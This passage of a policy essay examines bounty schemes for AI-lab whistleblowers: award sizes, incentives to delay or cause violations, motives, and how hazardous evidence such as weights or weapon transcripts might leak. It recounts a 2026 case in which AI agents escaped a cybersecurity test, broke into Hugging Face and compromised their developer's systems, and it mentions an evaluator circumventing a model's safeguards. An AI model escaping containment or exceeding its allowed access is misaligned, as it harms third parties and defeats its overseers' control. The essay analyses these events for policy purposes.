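The reasonable-belief test suits protection because nobody should lose their job over a sensible mistake, and an employer loses fairly little by not punishing one. But the test is too weak for awards. Suppose two evaluators study the same ambiguous result and reasonably disagree about whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen. The law can protect both of them when they speak. If a reasonable belief were enough for an award, though, the evaluator who concluded that the model can help could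 collect one even if she was wrong. The regulator would then have no fine to pay it from, since no court would penalise a lab merely because an employee had reasonable suspicions.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

One set of facts can support all three claims, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents' models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was a research model that only OpenAI staff could use.

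Suppose an OpenAI engineer had foreseen this in June. She might have had useful evidence. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour in its research environment back to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. She might also have pointed out that the tests lacked guardrails OpenAI used on its public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that those guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. But she could not have shown which company the agents would attack or how much damage they would do.

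Her warning would have earned her no money as a claim about danger. SB 53 might not even have protected her, because she would have needed reasonable cause to expect mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill, had it been law, would probably have protected her if OpenAI was ignoring the signs.

She would have struggled to find a breach of the law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency, and the act does not directly forbid a badly isolated test. After the intrusion, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI says it is "far from clear" how the laws of California, New York and Illinois apply.

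The doubt comes from SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. If the intrusion met neither description, OpenAI had no duty to report it under those provisions. OpenAI's framework must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI had promised specific controls there and not applied them, the engineer could still have claimed a breach.

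Her best claim might have been concealment. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company missed or ignored signs of escapes despite assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. If OpenAI had given such assurances by June, logs from May could have contradicted them. The state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

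The suit relies on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. It seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is below the SEC's threshold for an award. More than 200 incidents counted this way would exceed it. The court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, which could be a far larger sum.

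The engineer could therefore have earned an award only if California had a bounty for such cases, the state won, and her evidence helped prove the deception. If OpenAI had listened to her in June and fixed the fault, there would probably have been no intrusion, no lawsuit over it and no award.

### Who could judge the claims

OpenAI took weeks to establish what had happened, even though it had the logs. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it found out that its own models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. It published its findings 36 days later. Fortune (2026) reported that the findings ran to 37 pages and that the research groups METR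 and Redwood Research published another 91 pages on the agents' behaviour.

Public authorities had a harder time getting information. California's Attorney General served a subpoena in September, but when he sued in November, his office said OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. Other states also had to ask the company for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI describes the main model as internal-only. An office deciding on awards would have to keep released and internal models distinct, because some of SB 53's duties begin only when a developer makes a model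 available to others.

California splits AI safety reports between two offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers and the public, but the Institute for Law & AI says the office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. The Attorney General receives employees' danger claims and can sue, but has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law. The Institute says both offices need access to specialist expertise. SB 53 requires each office to publish anonymised information every year about the reports it has reviewed, but this only starts in January 2027, so it can't yet be used to judge how well the offices cope.

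The EU AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports its whistleblowing channel receives or how many specialists assess them. The EU's three-month deadline for feedback would often give the office enough time to assess a breach claim. For a disputed test result, the office might have little to report by then except that it was still investigating.

The Institute for Law & AI says no US federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The federal whistleblower bill would not create an office to assess employees' reports. In a retaliation case, the Secretary of Labor might have to decide whether an employee's fear was reasonable, but not whether the model was dangerous.

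An authority could hire outside evaluators, provided it chose what they examined. METR and Redwood looked only at events between 7 and 13 July, as OpenAI had asked, although the behaviour had begun in May. Some claims would take much less expertise to check. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI took only minutes to detect an agent escaping, but that the training run continued for another two hours. If a lab had promised to stop such runs immediately, the recorded times of the detection and the shutdown could prove the breach.

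### Paying for good warnings that prove wrong

Suppose 20 evaluators each warn of a different disaster, and each disaster has a one in ten chance of happening. On average, two will happen. The other 18 warnings will look wrong, even though they were just as well founded and the evaluators took the same risk with their careers. Some may look wrong only because the lab heeded them and fixed the fault in time. This is a strong argument for paying people according to the evidence they had when they reported.

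It is difficult to tell which warnings were well founded. Suppose 20 evaluators each warn of a different risk, and each risk has a 10% chance of occurring. Paying $1 million for each warning that comes true would cost $2 million on average, the same as paying $100,000 for each of the 20. Either way, each evaluator can expect $100,000. Now suppose another evaluator exaggerates a 1% risk. If the office pays only for warnings that come true, he can expect $10,000. If it pays for warnings that seem well founded and can't tell his from the others, he gets $100,000. Specialists would often be unable to tell a 10% risk from a 1% risk given the current state of evaluation science. The office would also need taxpayers' money or a levy on labs, because it would have no fine to draw on.

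A more workable programme would pay a fixed sum for evidence that specialists could confirm, such as a dangerous test result that the lab had not disclosed to the regulator. The office would pay even if it disagreed with the employee's prediction or the predicted disaster never happened. Employees could first check their reasoning with independent experts through Third Opinion, an existing AI Whistleblower Initiative service that lets insiders ask questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Employees with a well-argued fear but no such evidence would still get no award, and would depend on a protection law broad enough to cover their report.

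## How payment changes a reporter's motives and timing

An employee who thinks only about money will report a violation if she expects the award to be worth more than what she risks by reporting. For many AI safety violations, the award would be worth far less. When fines are large enough to raise the award above that risk, she may also have a reason to wait, to let the violation get worse, or even to help cause it.

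### What an award might be worth

Even without Dodd-Frank's $1 million threshold, the maximum fine for one SB 53 violation would yield an award of only $100,000 to $300,000, or about two to six months' pay for the median engineer at Anthropic. An earlier version would have allowed much larger awards, but legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

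European fines could be far higher, because the EU's AI Act lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A lab with a turnover of $5 billion could be fined $150 million. The EU pays no awards, but at the SEC's rates an employee who reported the violation would receive $15 million to $45 million, or 27 to 81 years of the median engineer's pay.

An engineer would have to weigh this against the risk to her career. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample of famous cases. Suppose she thinks she has a 50% chance of losing two years' pay. Her expected loss is then one year's pay, or $557,000 for the median Anthropic engineer. Suppose also that her report has a 20% chance of leading to a fine that the lab pays in full.

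| Fine | Award at 10 to 30% | Average value at a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (one SB 53 violation, ignoring the Dodd-Frank threshold) | $100,000 to $300,000 | $20,000 to $60,000 |
| $10 million (the earlier SB 53 maximum) | $1 million to $3 million | $200,000 to $600,000 |
| $30 million ($1 million a day for 30 days) | $3 million to $9 million | $600,000 to $1.8 million |
| $150 million (3% of a $5 billion turnover) | $15 million to $45 million | $3 million to $9 million |

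The award for one SB 53 violation covers only a small part of a reporter's average loss. An award from a $10 million fine covers that loss only if she receives at least 28% of the fine. With the European fine, her expected award exceeds her loss even at the lowest percentage and a 4% chance of success.

Other employees would weigh these sums differently. Somebody who has already left the industry risks much less. A star researcher may risk far more. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher who lost an offer like that by reporting would lose more than twice the largest award in the table.

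Many employees also own part of the company they would be reporting. If an engineer holds $2 million of her lab's shares and her report lowers their value by 10%, she loses $200,000 even if nobody retaliates against her. That loss could cancel out the whole award for a small violation.

Past awards are a poor guide to what any one person will receive. The SEC awarded $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 and just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, according to *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), a blog post by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The average per person fell from about $5.4 million to about $1.25 million.

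### Waiting while the fine grows

Some proposed laws would fine a lab for every day a violation continues. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from which the FRONTIER Act came. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, and *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that this maximum would apply to each violation separately. The draft included no awards, so the following example combines its fines with the SEC's award percentages.

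Suppose a lab stops running a safety check that its published framework requires, and an engineer notices on the tenth day. If she reports it immediately and the lab restarts the check, the fine can be at most $10 million, and a 20% award would be $2 million. If she waits until the hundredth day while the lab keeps working without the check, the fine can reach $100 million and the award $20 million. Each day she waits can add as much as $200,000 to her award, which is more than a third of the median engineer's annual pay.

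Waiting is risky, because a colleague may report first and leave her with nothing. Whether it is worth the risk depends on how long the violation has lasted. One more day increases the award by a tenth on day 10, but by only a hundredth on day 100. If *h* is the chance that somebody else reports on any given day, she gains on average by waiting until roughly day 1/*h*. With a 10% daily chance, she should report as soon as she notices the violation on day 10. With a 2% chance, she does best by waiting until about day 50. The temptation to wait is therefore strongest when few people know about the violation, as would often be true of tests on an unreleased model.

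The SEC discourages waiting by reducing awards for unreasonable delay. A late reporter also loses the presumption in favour of a 30% award that applies in smaller cases. These rules work reasonably well when the fine doesn't depend on the date of the report, but they would often fail with daily fines, because the law guarantees successful whistleblowers at least 10% between them. If the fine grew by $1 million a day, an engineer who reported on day 10 could receive 30% of $10 million, or $3 million. If she waited until day 100 and the SEC made the largest reduction it could, she would still receive 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. A cut from 30% to 10% offsets the gain from waiting only until the fine has tripled, which here happens on day 30. The SEC's rules also forbid it from lowering her percentage merely because the award is large.

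A programme with daily fines could instead base the award only on the days before the employee learned of the violation. The engineer would receive a share of $10 million whether she reported on day 10 or day 100, so she would gain nothing by waiting. She might claim to have noticed later than she did, but emails and access records would often show the true date. Someone who noticed on the first day would earn very little under this rule, so the programme might add a fixed payment for reporting within two weeks.

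The same rule would prevent a problem with the look-back period. Suppose the engineer tells the lab's compliance office on day 10, the office does nothing, and she uses the full 120 days before writing to the regulator. By then the maximum fine is $130 million. The regulator could hardly call her delay unreasonable when its own rules allowed it, yet she would have gained from the lab's inaction. If the award were based on the first ten days, she could still give the lab time to act, but she would not earn more if it failed to.

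The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act keeps the draft's daily fines and would add larger ones for the most urgent cases. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). At the SEC's rates, the maximum fine would add $1 million to $3 million to an award for each day the lab disobeyed. State laws cap penalties at lower levels than the June draft, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so they create less temptation to delay a report.

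The SEC's record gives only a rough idea of how often whistleblowers wait too long. The agency reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025, up from three the year before, according to Outten & Golden. More people may have waited, or the SEC may have become stricter. The SEC doesn't explain in its report why the eight delayed, and fear of losing a job would explain it as well as greed. People who expect no award can also delay. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but some took longer, and few of them stood to receive any payment.

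### Taking part in the violation

An employee could also increase her award by helping to cause the violation. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would require a lab to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one had happened. An engineer could deliberately set up a test badly, tell nobody for 33 days after an AI agent briefly escapes from it, and then report the lab to the regulator for missing the deadline.

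If a court treated the engineer's knowledge as the lab's, the fine for being 30 days late could reach $30 million, though the lab could argue that it knew nothing. Even a 10% award would pay her $3 million for a violation she had created.

The SEC reduced awards for complicity four times in fiscal 2025, but these reductions can't take an award below 10%, so they would not be enough to deter the engineer. A more effective SEC rule excludes from the award calculation any sanction that the whistleblower has to pay, and any sanction against a company based substantially on conduct that the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. Under a rule like this, the engineer would get nothing for the missed deadline.

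Denying awards to everyone who took part in the wrongdoing would go too far. Beri and Baker judge that between 20 and 33% of the whistleblowers in their sample were complicit. An employee who deleted test records on a manager's orders may be the only person who can prove that the manager gave the orders, and reporting exposes her to punishment as well as retaliation. Her evidence may be worth a reduced award. The manager who planned the deletion should not receive an award for reporting it.

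The rule needs careful wording for red-teamers, whose job is to provoke models into behaving dangerously. A red-teamer who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has caused the model's misbehaviour, but not any lawbreaking by the lab. If executives then hide her result, she is not responsible for the concealment and should not lose part of an award for it.

### Rivals and grudges

Employees may report to hurt somebody or to help a competitor. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least 10 of their 30 cases and lacked the evidence to judge nine others. They also describe the AI industry as tight-knit, and people who move between a few competing labs may have personal and financial reasons to harm a former employer.

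Suppose an engineer accepts a job at a rival lab, with $3 million of its shares, and then reports her old employer a week before it releases a new model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could suspend the release for up to 45 days while it investigated an imminent catastrophic risk. The delay might raise the value of her new shares by more than she could expect to receive from an award. She would have this motive even if the programme paid no awards, so the programme would still have to deal with reports like hers.

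Her report may still be accurate. If the old lab's records show that it skipped a required test, that evidence is the same whether she wants to protect the public, earn $5 million or embarrass her former manager. An official can ask for the records without trusting her.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the independent auditors that labs would have to hire could have no financial interest in the lab, and their fees could not depend on their findings. A bounty allows both conflicts, since the whistleblower often owns shares in the lab and earns money only if officials find a violation. Stricter rules for auditors are reasonable because other people rely on an auditor's judgment, while a regulator needs a whistleblower's report only as a starting point for its own investigation.

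Motive matters more when investigators have to rely on the employee's judgment. She may leave out a message showing that the lab ran the missing test a day later, or describe an ambiguous result as alarming. This is hardest to detect in claims that a model is dangerous, because specialists may disagree even when they have all the evidence. An AI office could ask reporters to disclose, in confidence, any job offers from rival labs, shares in those labs, and disputes with their own lab. Staff could use the answers to decide what to check first, while still paying people whose reports turned out to be true.

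Ganz and Koch think whistleblowers should be protected from retaliation whatever their motives, because employers often point to mixed motives to defeat valid claims. Similarly, the SEC doesn't include a bad motive among its reasons for reducing an award. Ganz and Koch would also protect whistleblowers regardless of how much time had passed since the wrongdoing. A bounty programme can be stricter about delay, because an employee who reports late loses part of a payment, whereas without protection she could lose her job.

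### Whether money weakens moral motives

A badly designed bounty could be worse than none if the money weakens people's moral motives for reporting, an effect called crowding out. An evaluator might stay silent because she worries that her colleagues would think she reported for the award. Or she might ask whether reporting pays instead of whether it is right, and the table above suggests that reporting a minor violation usually would not pay.

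Moral and selfish reasons often went together in Beri and Baker's sample. Of the eight people with a financial motive, five hoped for money from outside the organisation, such as a share of a False Claims Act recovery, and five expected some payoff from their own employer, so two hoped for both. Only one person seemed to want fame or status. Between 7% and 37% acted for moral reasons alone.

These figures can't show whether money drives out moral motives, because the sample would not include an engineer who kept quiet because an award made reporting feel mercenary. The 87% who had moral motives could be a reason to worry about bounties, since they are the people whose motives payment could weaken most. But some of them also wanted money and reported anyway, which could instead be a reason not to worry.

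A 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues, which Beri and Baker cite, comes closer to the question because its subjects could expect to be paid. The 26 whistleblowers had brought qui tam suits against drug companies and were entitled to 15 to 25% of what the government recovered. They named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. A large award evidently doesn't prevent people from seeing their own conduct as moral. But people who sued for a share of millions of dollars have a reason to stress their better motives, and this study too leaves out anyone the award discouraged.

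Wallmeier's 2023 review, on which Beri and Baker rely, found that payment increases reporting overall, but that experiments conflict on whether it crowds out other motives for reporting.

Both conclusions can be true. Suppose 100 employees each see a violation, and 40 would report it without an award. A large award persuades another 30 to report but puts off 10 of the original 40, so 60 report. An experimenter who counted only the total would find that the award worked and might miss the 10 people it put off. A small award may persuade only five new people while still putting off 10, so 35 report, fewer than with no award. Studies of large and small awards could therefore disagree about whether payment helps, even if people respond to money in the same way in both.

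An award may also attract people who know different things from the people it puts off. If the 10 who stay silent are evaluators with direct evidence of a dangerous model, and the 30 newcomers know mainly about late filings, the public could be worse off even though more people have reported. Neither the motives that Beri and Baker recorded nor the SEC's totals show whether this happens.

Under a programme modelled on Dodd-Frank, a single violation of SB 53 would fall below the minimum threshold for payment. An employee who discovered one might conclude that the government considers it too small to matter, although it could be the first sign of something worse. This effect is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated. An AI office could easily guard against it by stating clearly that it investigates reports of every size, and by using the threshold only to decide who gets paid.

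An AI programme could also keep the report separate from the request for money, as the SEC does. Whistleblowers there claim an award only after the agency has won its case, so someone who dislikes being paid can report a fraud and never apply. The AI programme could let people give up the award when they report, or send it to a charity they have no connection with. This might help employees who don't want to think of themselves as informing for money. It would do less for those who worry about what colleagues think, because their colleagues may never learn that they refused the award.

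The effect of payment depends on why AI employees stay silent. Beri and Baker cite a 2009 paper by Heyes and Kapur which shows that the best policy towards whistleblowers varies with their motives. An employee who wants money will respond to a higher percentage or a better chance of winning an award, but one who wants to stop a danger needs to believe that somebody will act on her report. Doubt about this discouraged between 40 and 83% of the whistleblowers in the sample. If most safety researchers mainly want to stop a danger, an office would probably hear from more of them by hiring specialists who could act quickly than by raising the award from 20 to 30%.

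## Hazardous technical details in paid reports

To earn an award, an employee has to give the authorities evidence they can use. Evidence about AI safety may include hazardous technical details, which could help someone cause harm or steal a model. Anyone who receives a copy could leak it, by accident or on purpose. The harm a leak could do depends on what the employee put in the report, and investigators can often prove a violation without the hazardous details.

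### What the evidence could do if it spread

The most dangerous thing an employee could copy is a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the lab's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. Details of an unfixed security weakness are nearly as dangerous, because they could help someone steal the weights.

Test outputs can also be dangerous. An evaluator who checks whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack may end up with a transcript containing that help. Instructions for making a pathogen still work after the lab has corrected the model that wrote them, whereas a description of a security weakness is mostly harmless once the lab has fixed it.

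A trade secret is information, such as a training method, that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that a company takes reasonable steps to protect. If it spreads, the lab itself usually suffers most. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a whistleblower law protected every disclosure about advanced models, companies could obtain their rivals' weights and methods by hiring people who had access to them. However, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that a lab's testing process might be a trade secret while its result, such as a finding of substantial risk, might not be.

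The rest of the evidence is ordinary records, such as emails, approvals and dates. These are mainly a risk to the people named in them, including the reporter.

| Material | Harm if it spread | A likely place for a leak | What the report could contain instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Others could run the model without safeguards | The employee's own copy | The name of the model version |
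| Unfixed security weakness | A thief could use it to steal the model | The agency, before the lab has fixed the weakness | Which system is affected and who at the lab knows |
| Dangerous test output | Others could follow the instructions | An outside expert's files or a legislative hearing | The score, the date and where the transcript is |
| Trade secret | Competitors could copy the lab's methods | Court filings | What the method led to, without explaining it |
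| Ordinary record | It could identify the reporter | Any stage | Usually the record itself, without unnecessary names |

The claims most likely to earn money often need the least hazardous evidence. Emails, dates and scores may be enough to prove a breach or concealment. An employee is most likely to need a hazardous transcript to support a claim of danger, which a bounty paid from fines doesn't reward. Reports of poor security are an exception if the law requires labs to protect their models, because the evidence may describe how to break in.

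### From the employee to the legislature

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon, but executives tell California officials that the test found nothing. She has a folder containing the transcript, her method for getting past the model's safeguards, the scores, and emails in which executives changed the summary.

The first possible leak is from her own copy. If she moves the folder to a home computer, it leaves the lab's protection before anyone receives a report, and it may stay there for years. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* tells people to keep a copy of everything they submit. The SEC's *Form WB-APP*, which people use to claim an award after a case ends, has asked for supporting documents in their possession.

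A whistleblower's lawyer may also end up holding the hazardous details. The SEC requires anonymous whistleblowers who want an award to have a lawyer, who must keep the original signed tip form. Law firms are used to keeping secrets, but few are likely to have storage secure enough for instructions on making a chemical weapon.

The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* explains that the agency can use submissions in its own legal proceedings and share them with state agencies, other federal agencies and foreign authorities. Sharing makes sense for fraud, which often crosses borders. But if an AI regulator adopted the same rule, the transcript could reach several offices that didn't know how to handle it.

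A regulator short of technical staff might also send the folder to an outside expert. The expert could store the transcript carelessly or, if he also advised a rival lab, share trade secrets with it.

If the case goes to court, the company will want to see the evidence against it. In a 2017 dispute before the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, defendants in a qui tam case tried to obtain the two statements of evidence that the whistleblower had given the government, after he gave them copies with almost everything blacked out. Each exchange of evidence can expose a lab's secrets to more lawyers and experts, and documents filed in court may later become public.

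Finally, the evaluator might go to Congress, as the federal whistleblower bill would allow. A committee could hear her in public, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate. If a member read part of the transcript aloud, the disclosure could not be reversed.

By now the evaluator, her lawyer, the regulator, a second agency, the expert and the court might all have copies. If each kept its copy for six years, and each copy had an independent 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 30%. If only two of them had copies and destroyed them after a year, the chance would be about 2%. The 1% is invented, but six years is realistic. The government took that long just to decide not to join a suit against the defence company Raytheon, according to the law firm Proskauer's account, *United States ex rel. Mateski v. Raytheon* (2016).

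### Whether payment makes leaks more likely

Payment gives people a reason to include more detail. In *SEC Whistleblower Program*, Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, advises them to explain in detail why their tip deserves attention ahead of thousands of others. In a qui tam suit, the whistleblower must go further and give the government "substantially all material evidence and information" they possess, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 932*.

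Detail can also decide whether a court dismisses a qui tam suit. Raytheon persuaded a trial court to dismiss the case against it on the grounds that the project's problems were already public. Proskauer recounts that an appeals court reversed the dismissal because the whistleblower's allegations differed in degree and kind from the very general public information.

An employee who doesn't know which document will win the case may copy everything. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that one more folder will secure a $3 million award, copying it is worth $30,000 to her on average. Copying the folder takes a minute, and most of the harm from a leak would fall on other people.

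In *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems*, Judge Gould (2011) describes how Cafasso, chief scientist at the military supplier, came to believe that the company was hiding inventions the government had a right to use. After learning that she would lose her job, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of data in anticipation of a qui tam suit. According to the National Law Review, the files included other contractors' trade secrets, sensitive government information and at least one patent application under a secrecy order. She later refused to identify which of the thousands of documents supported her case.

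Cafasso's suit failed because she could not identify any false claim for government money, and the company won its counterclaims against her over the copying. Her case is the clearest example of someone copying far too much while preparing to seek a share of a recovery. But the prospect of money may not have caused the copying, because she also sued over her dismissal and might have wanted the documents for that.

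Other whistleblowers have been more careful. The Federal Bar Association (2016) describes a case against Masimo, a medical technology company, in which whistleblowers took only documents relevant to the alleged fraud, and the court let them use these despite their nondisclosure agreements. A bounty programme could encourage such restraint by reducing the award of anyone who copied hazardous material they didn't need.

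Payment may also lead people to report to several authorities. An employee whose lab lied about a test might have a claim under SB 53, a securities claim and a qui tam claim, and might not know which would pay. SB 53's small fines would give her a reason to try the other two. A qui tam whistleblower may also send the complaint and evidence to state and local authorities, although the U.S. Code requires those authorities to observe the same secrecy as everyone else in the case.

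A confidential channel that pays for reports could keep some hazardous detail out of the press. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but would have preferred "more direct and structured channels". The employee did not mention money, but an award would add a reason to use such a channel, because a qui tam suit can fail if its allegations are already public, and the SEC pays only for information that people submit to it.

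Wilson and colleagues also find few examples of whistleblowers who damaged a company by revealing trade secrets. In the cases the group knows of, the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood-testing technology did not work. Some of its members run services for whistleblowers, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The finding is reasonable evidence that leaks of commercial secrets are rare, but we can infer little from it about weapons transcripts, which whistleblowers in other industries seldom have.

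The evidence on both effects therefore consists of a few cases and one employee's opinion. It doesn't show whether a bounty would prevent more leaks than it caused. Legislators have more control over the harmful effect, since they can write rules about what a paid report should contain.

### Legal protection and its gaps

Stealing a trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2018). In 2016, Congress added immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers as 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal, which the public cannot see.

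Besides the gap for dangers that break no law, the immunity has several limits that matter for a bounty programme:

- The immunity covers disclosure, and does not excuse otherwise unlawful ways of getting the information. An engineer who breaks into a restricted folder could be liable for that even if she sends its contents to the right official.
- It applies to trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of a nondisclosure agreement. The court in the Masimo case refused to enforce such agreements, but an employee can't be sure that another court would do the same.
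- The disclosure must be "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation, and a company might argue that an employee who hoped for an award had another purpose. The section does not mention awards, so a law that created a bounty should settle the point.
- The immunity depends on who receives the secret and why. It sets no rules for storing it, and treats a weapons transcript like a pricing formula.

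Employees may not know that they have this protection. Employers are supposed to mention it in confidentiality agreements, but an employer that leaves it out loses only the right to extra damages and legal fees if it sues the employee. In a survey that Wilson and colleagues cite, another AI employee said they believed that reporting to the government would have breached their agreements with the company.

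A qui tam whistleblower instead files the complaint under seal, so the company does not receive it at first. The government has 60 days to investigate and can ask the court for more time. A court opinion published by the New Jersey Courts (2015) quotes earlier rulings that the secrecy is meant to let the government study the evidence and to protect criminal investigations. That purpose is largely gone once the government has decided whether to take over the case.

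Courts have therefore been reluctant to extend the secrecy indefinitely. In *US by Dept. of Defense v. Caci Intern. Inc* (1995), a federal judge in the Southern District of New York reasoned that the law may limit how long the government can keep material sealed. In *United States ex rel v. Newport Sensors, Inc. et al* (2015), the government declined to take over the case and asked to keep documents sealed, but a federal judge in the Central District of California refused.

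A judge would probably agree to seal instructions for making a nerve agent, but leaving them out of the complaint is safer. As Gould explains, a fraud complaint must set out "the who, what, when, where, and how" of the misconduct. The evaluator could do that with names, dates and the false summary.

The SEC's extra confidentiality for whistleblowers mostly protects their identities. Its tip form, *Form TCR*, has people list any documents that could reveal who they are, but not documents that could help somebody cause harm. An AI office could add a question about the second kind and tell people to describe those documents instead of attaching them.

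Classified information needs separate channels. Employees and contractors of US intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Section 1833(b) does not excuse breaches of secrecy laws, so a lab employee working on a classified government project should not put the details in an ordinary tip. But much of the hazardous material at a lab comes from the lab's own research and has never been classified. An employee who reports it would have to use ordinary channels, which may have no special rules for handling it.

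Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the EU AI Office's reporting tool, describe it as the first whistleblowing channel in the world to specialise in AI. Under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, authorities can use or disclose trade secrets from a report only as far as they need to in order to follow it up. A secure tool protects the copy sent through it, but not the one on the reporter's laptop. An American employee who sent her lab's trade secrets to the AI Office might also have no immunity at home, because section 1833(b) refers to federal, state and local officials.

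The Institute for Law & AI suggests designating a government office to receive AI reports, ideally one experienced in handling sensitive information about AI security. If labs worried about their trade secrets, the law could protect only reports made to that office. Fewer copies would then circulate, but an employee who distrusted the office would have no other protected way to report. The federal whistleblower bill, by contrast, also protects reports to supervisors and members of Congress.

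### Reporting in stages

An employee can often avoid copying hazardous details by telling the authority what happened and where the records are. The authority then uses its own legal powers to obtain them. The SEC's form already allows for this, since reporters use it to describe the "availability and location" of evidence they do not have.

The evaluator could write her report without including anything that would help someone make a weapon. She could write that on 4 May her team recorded a score above the limit in the lab's safety framework, and that the score is in the release review for a named model. She could add that the summary sent to the state on 9 May did not include this score, and that three colleagues saw both documents.

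The authority would then order the lab to preserve its records and demand the review and the summary. Those two documents might settle the matter. A specialist would need the transcript only if the lab disputed what the score meant, and could read it in a secure room without taking a copy. A US safety rule for highly hazardous chemicals, cited by Wilson and colleagues, works in a similar way. Employers must make trade secrets available for accident investigations and compliance audits, but can ask for confidentiality agreements.

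The lab could delete or alter the records before investigators get them. The evaluator could reduce this risk by including a digital fingerprint of each important file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file but doesn't reveal its contents. If the lab later produced a version with a different fingerprint, investigators would know to ask why. But a fingerprint can't restore a deleted file, so the authority has to act quickly. California's Attorney General was still waiting for answers from OpenAI about two months after his subpoena. If the evaluator had good reason to expect the lab to destroy the evidence, she might be justified in copying the score and the emails, but she would still seldom need the transcript.

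Staged reporting also works only if the authority can demand records. It should work for most claims that a lab broke a rule or lied about a test. It may fail when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, because the authority may have no right to see the lab's files. The employee would then have to choose between giving a vague warning and including hazardous details.

An employee might still copy the transcript if she feared that the authority would claim to have found it independently. The award rules would need to address that fear, perhaps by treating her as the source of any evidence the authority obtained from the places she named. She would then earn as much for saying where a document was as for handing it over. The SEC similarly gives employees credit for what their company discloses after an internal report.

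### Coordinated disclosure and confidential advice

Computer security researchers have long had to report dangerous information without spreading it. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the maker can't ignore them.

An employee who found an unfixed security weakness at a lab could give the technical details to the lab's security team and tell the regulator only that a serious weakness existed and when she had reported it. If the lab missed the regulator's deadline, the regulator could send its own inspectors. The public might eventually learn that the lab had left its model poorly protected, but not how to break in.

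Coordinated disclosure works less well for the other kinds of evidence. Publishing a dangerous test output would be harmful even after the lab had corrected the model. If executives have concealed a result, telling them first gives them time to hide it better.

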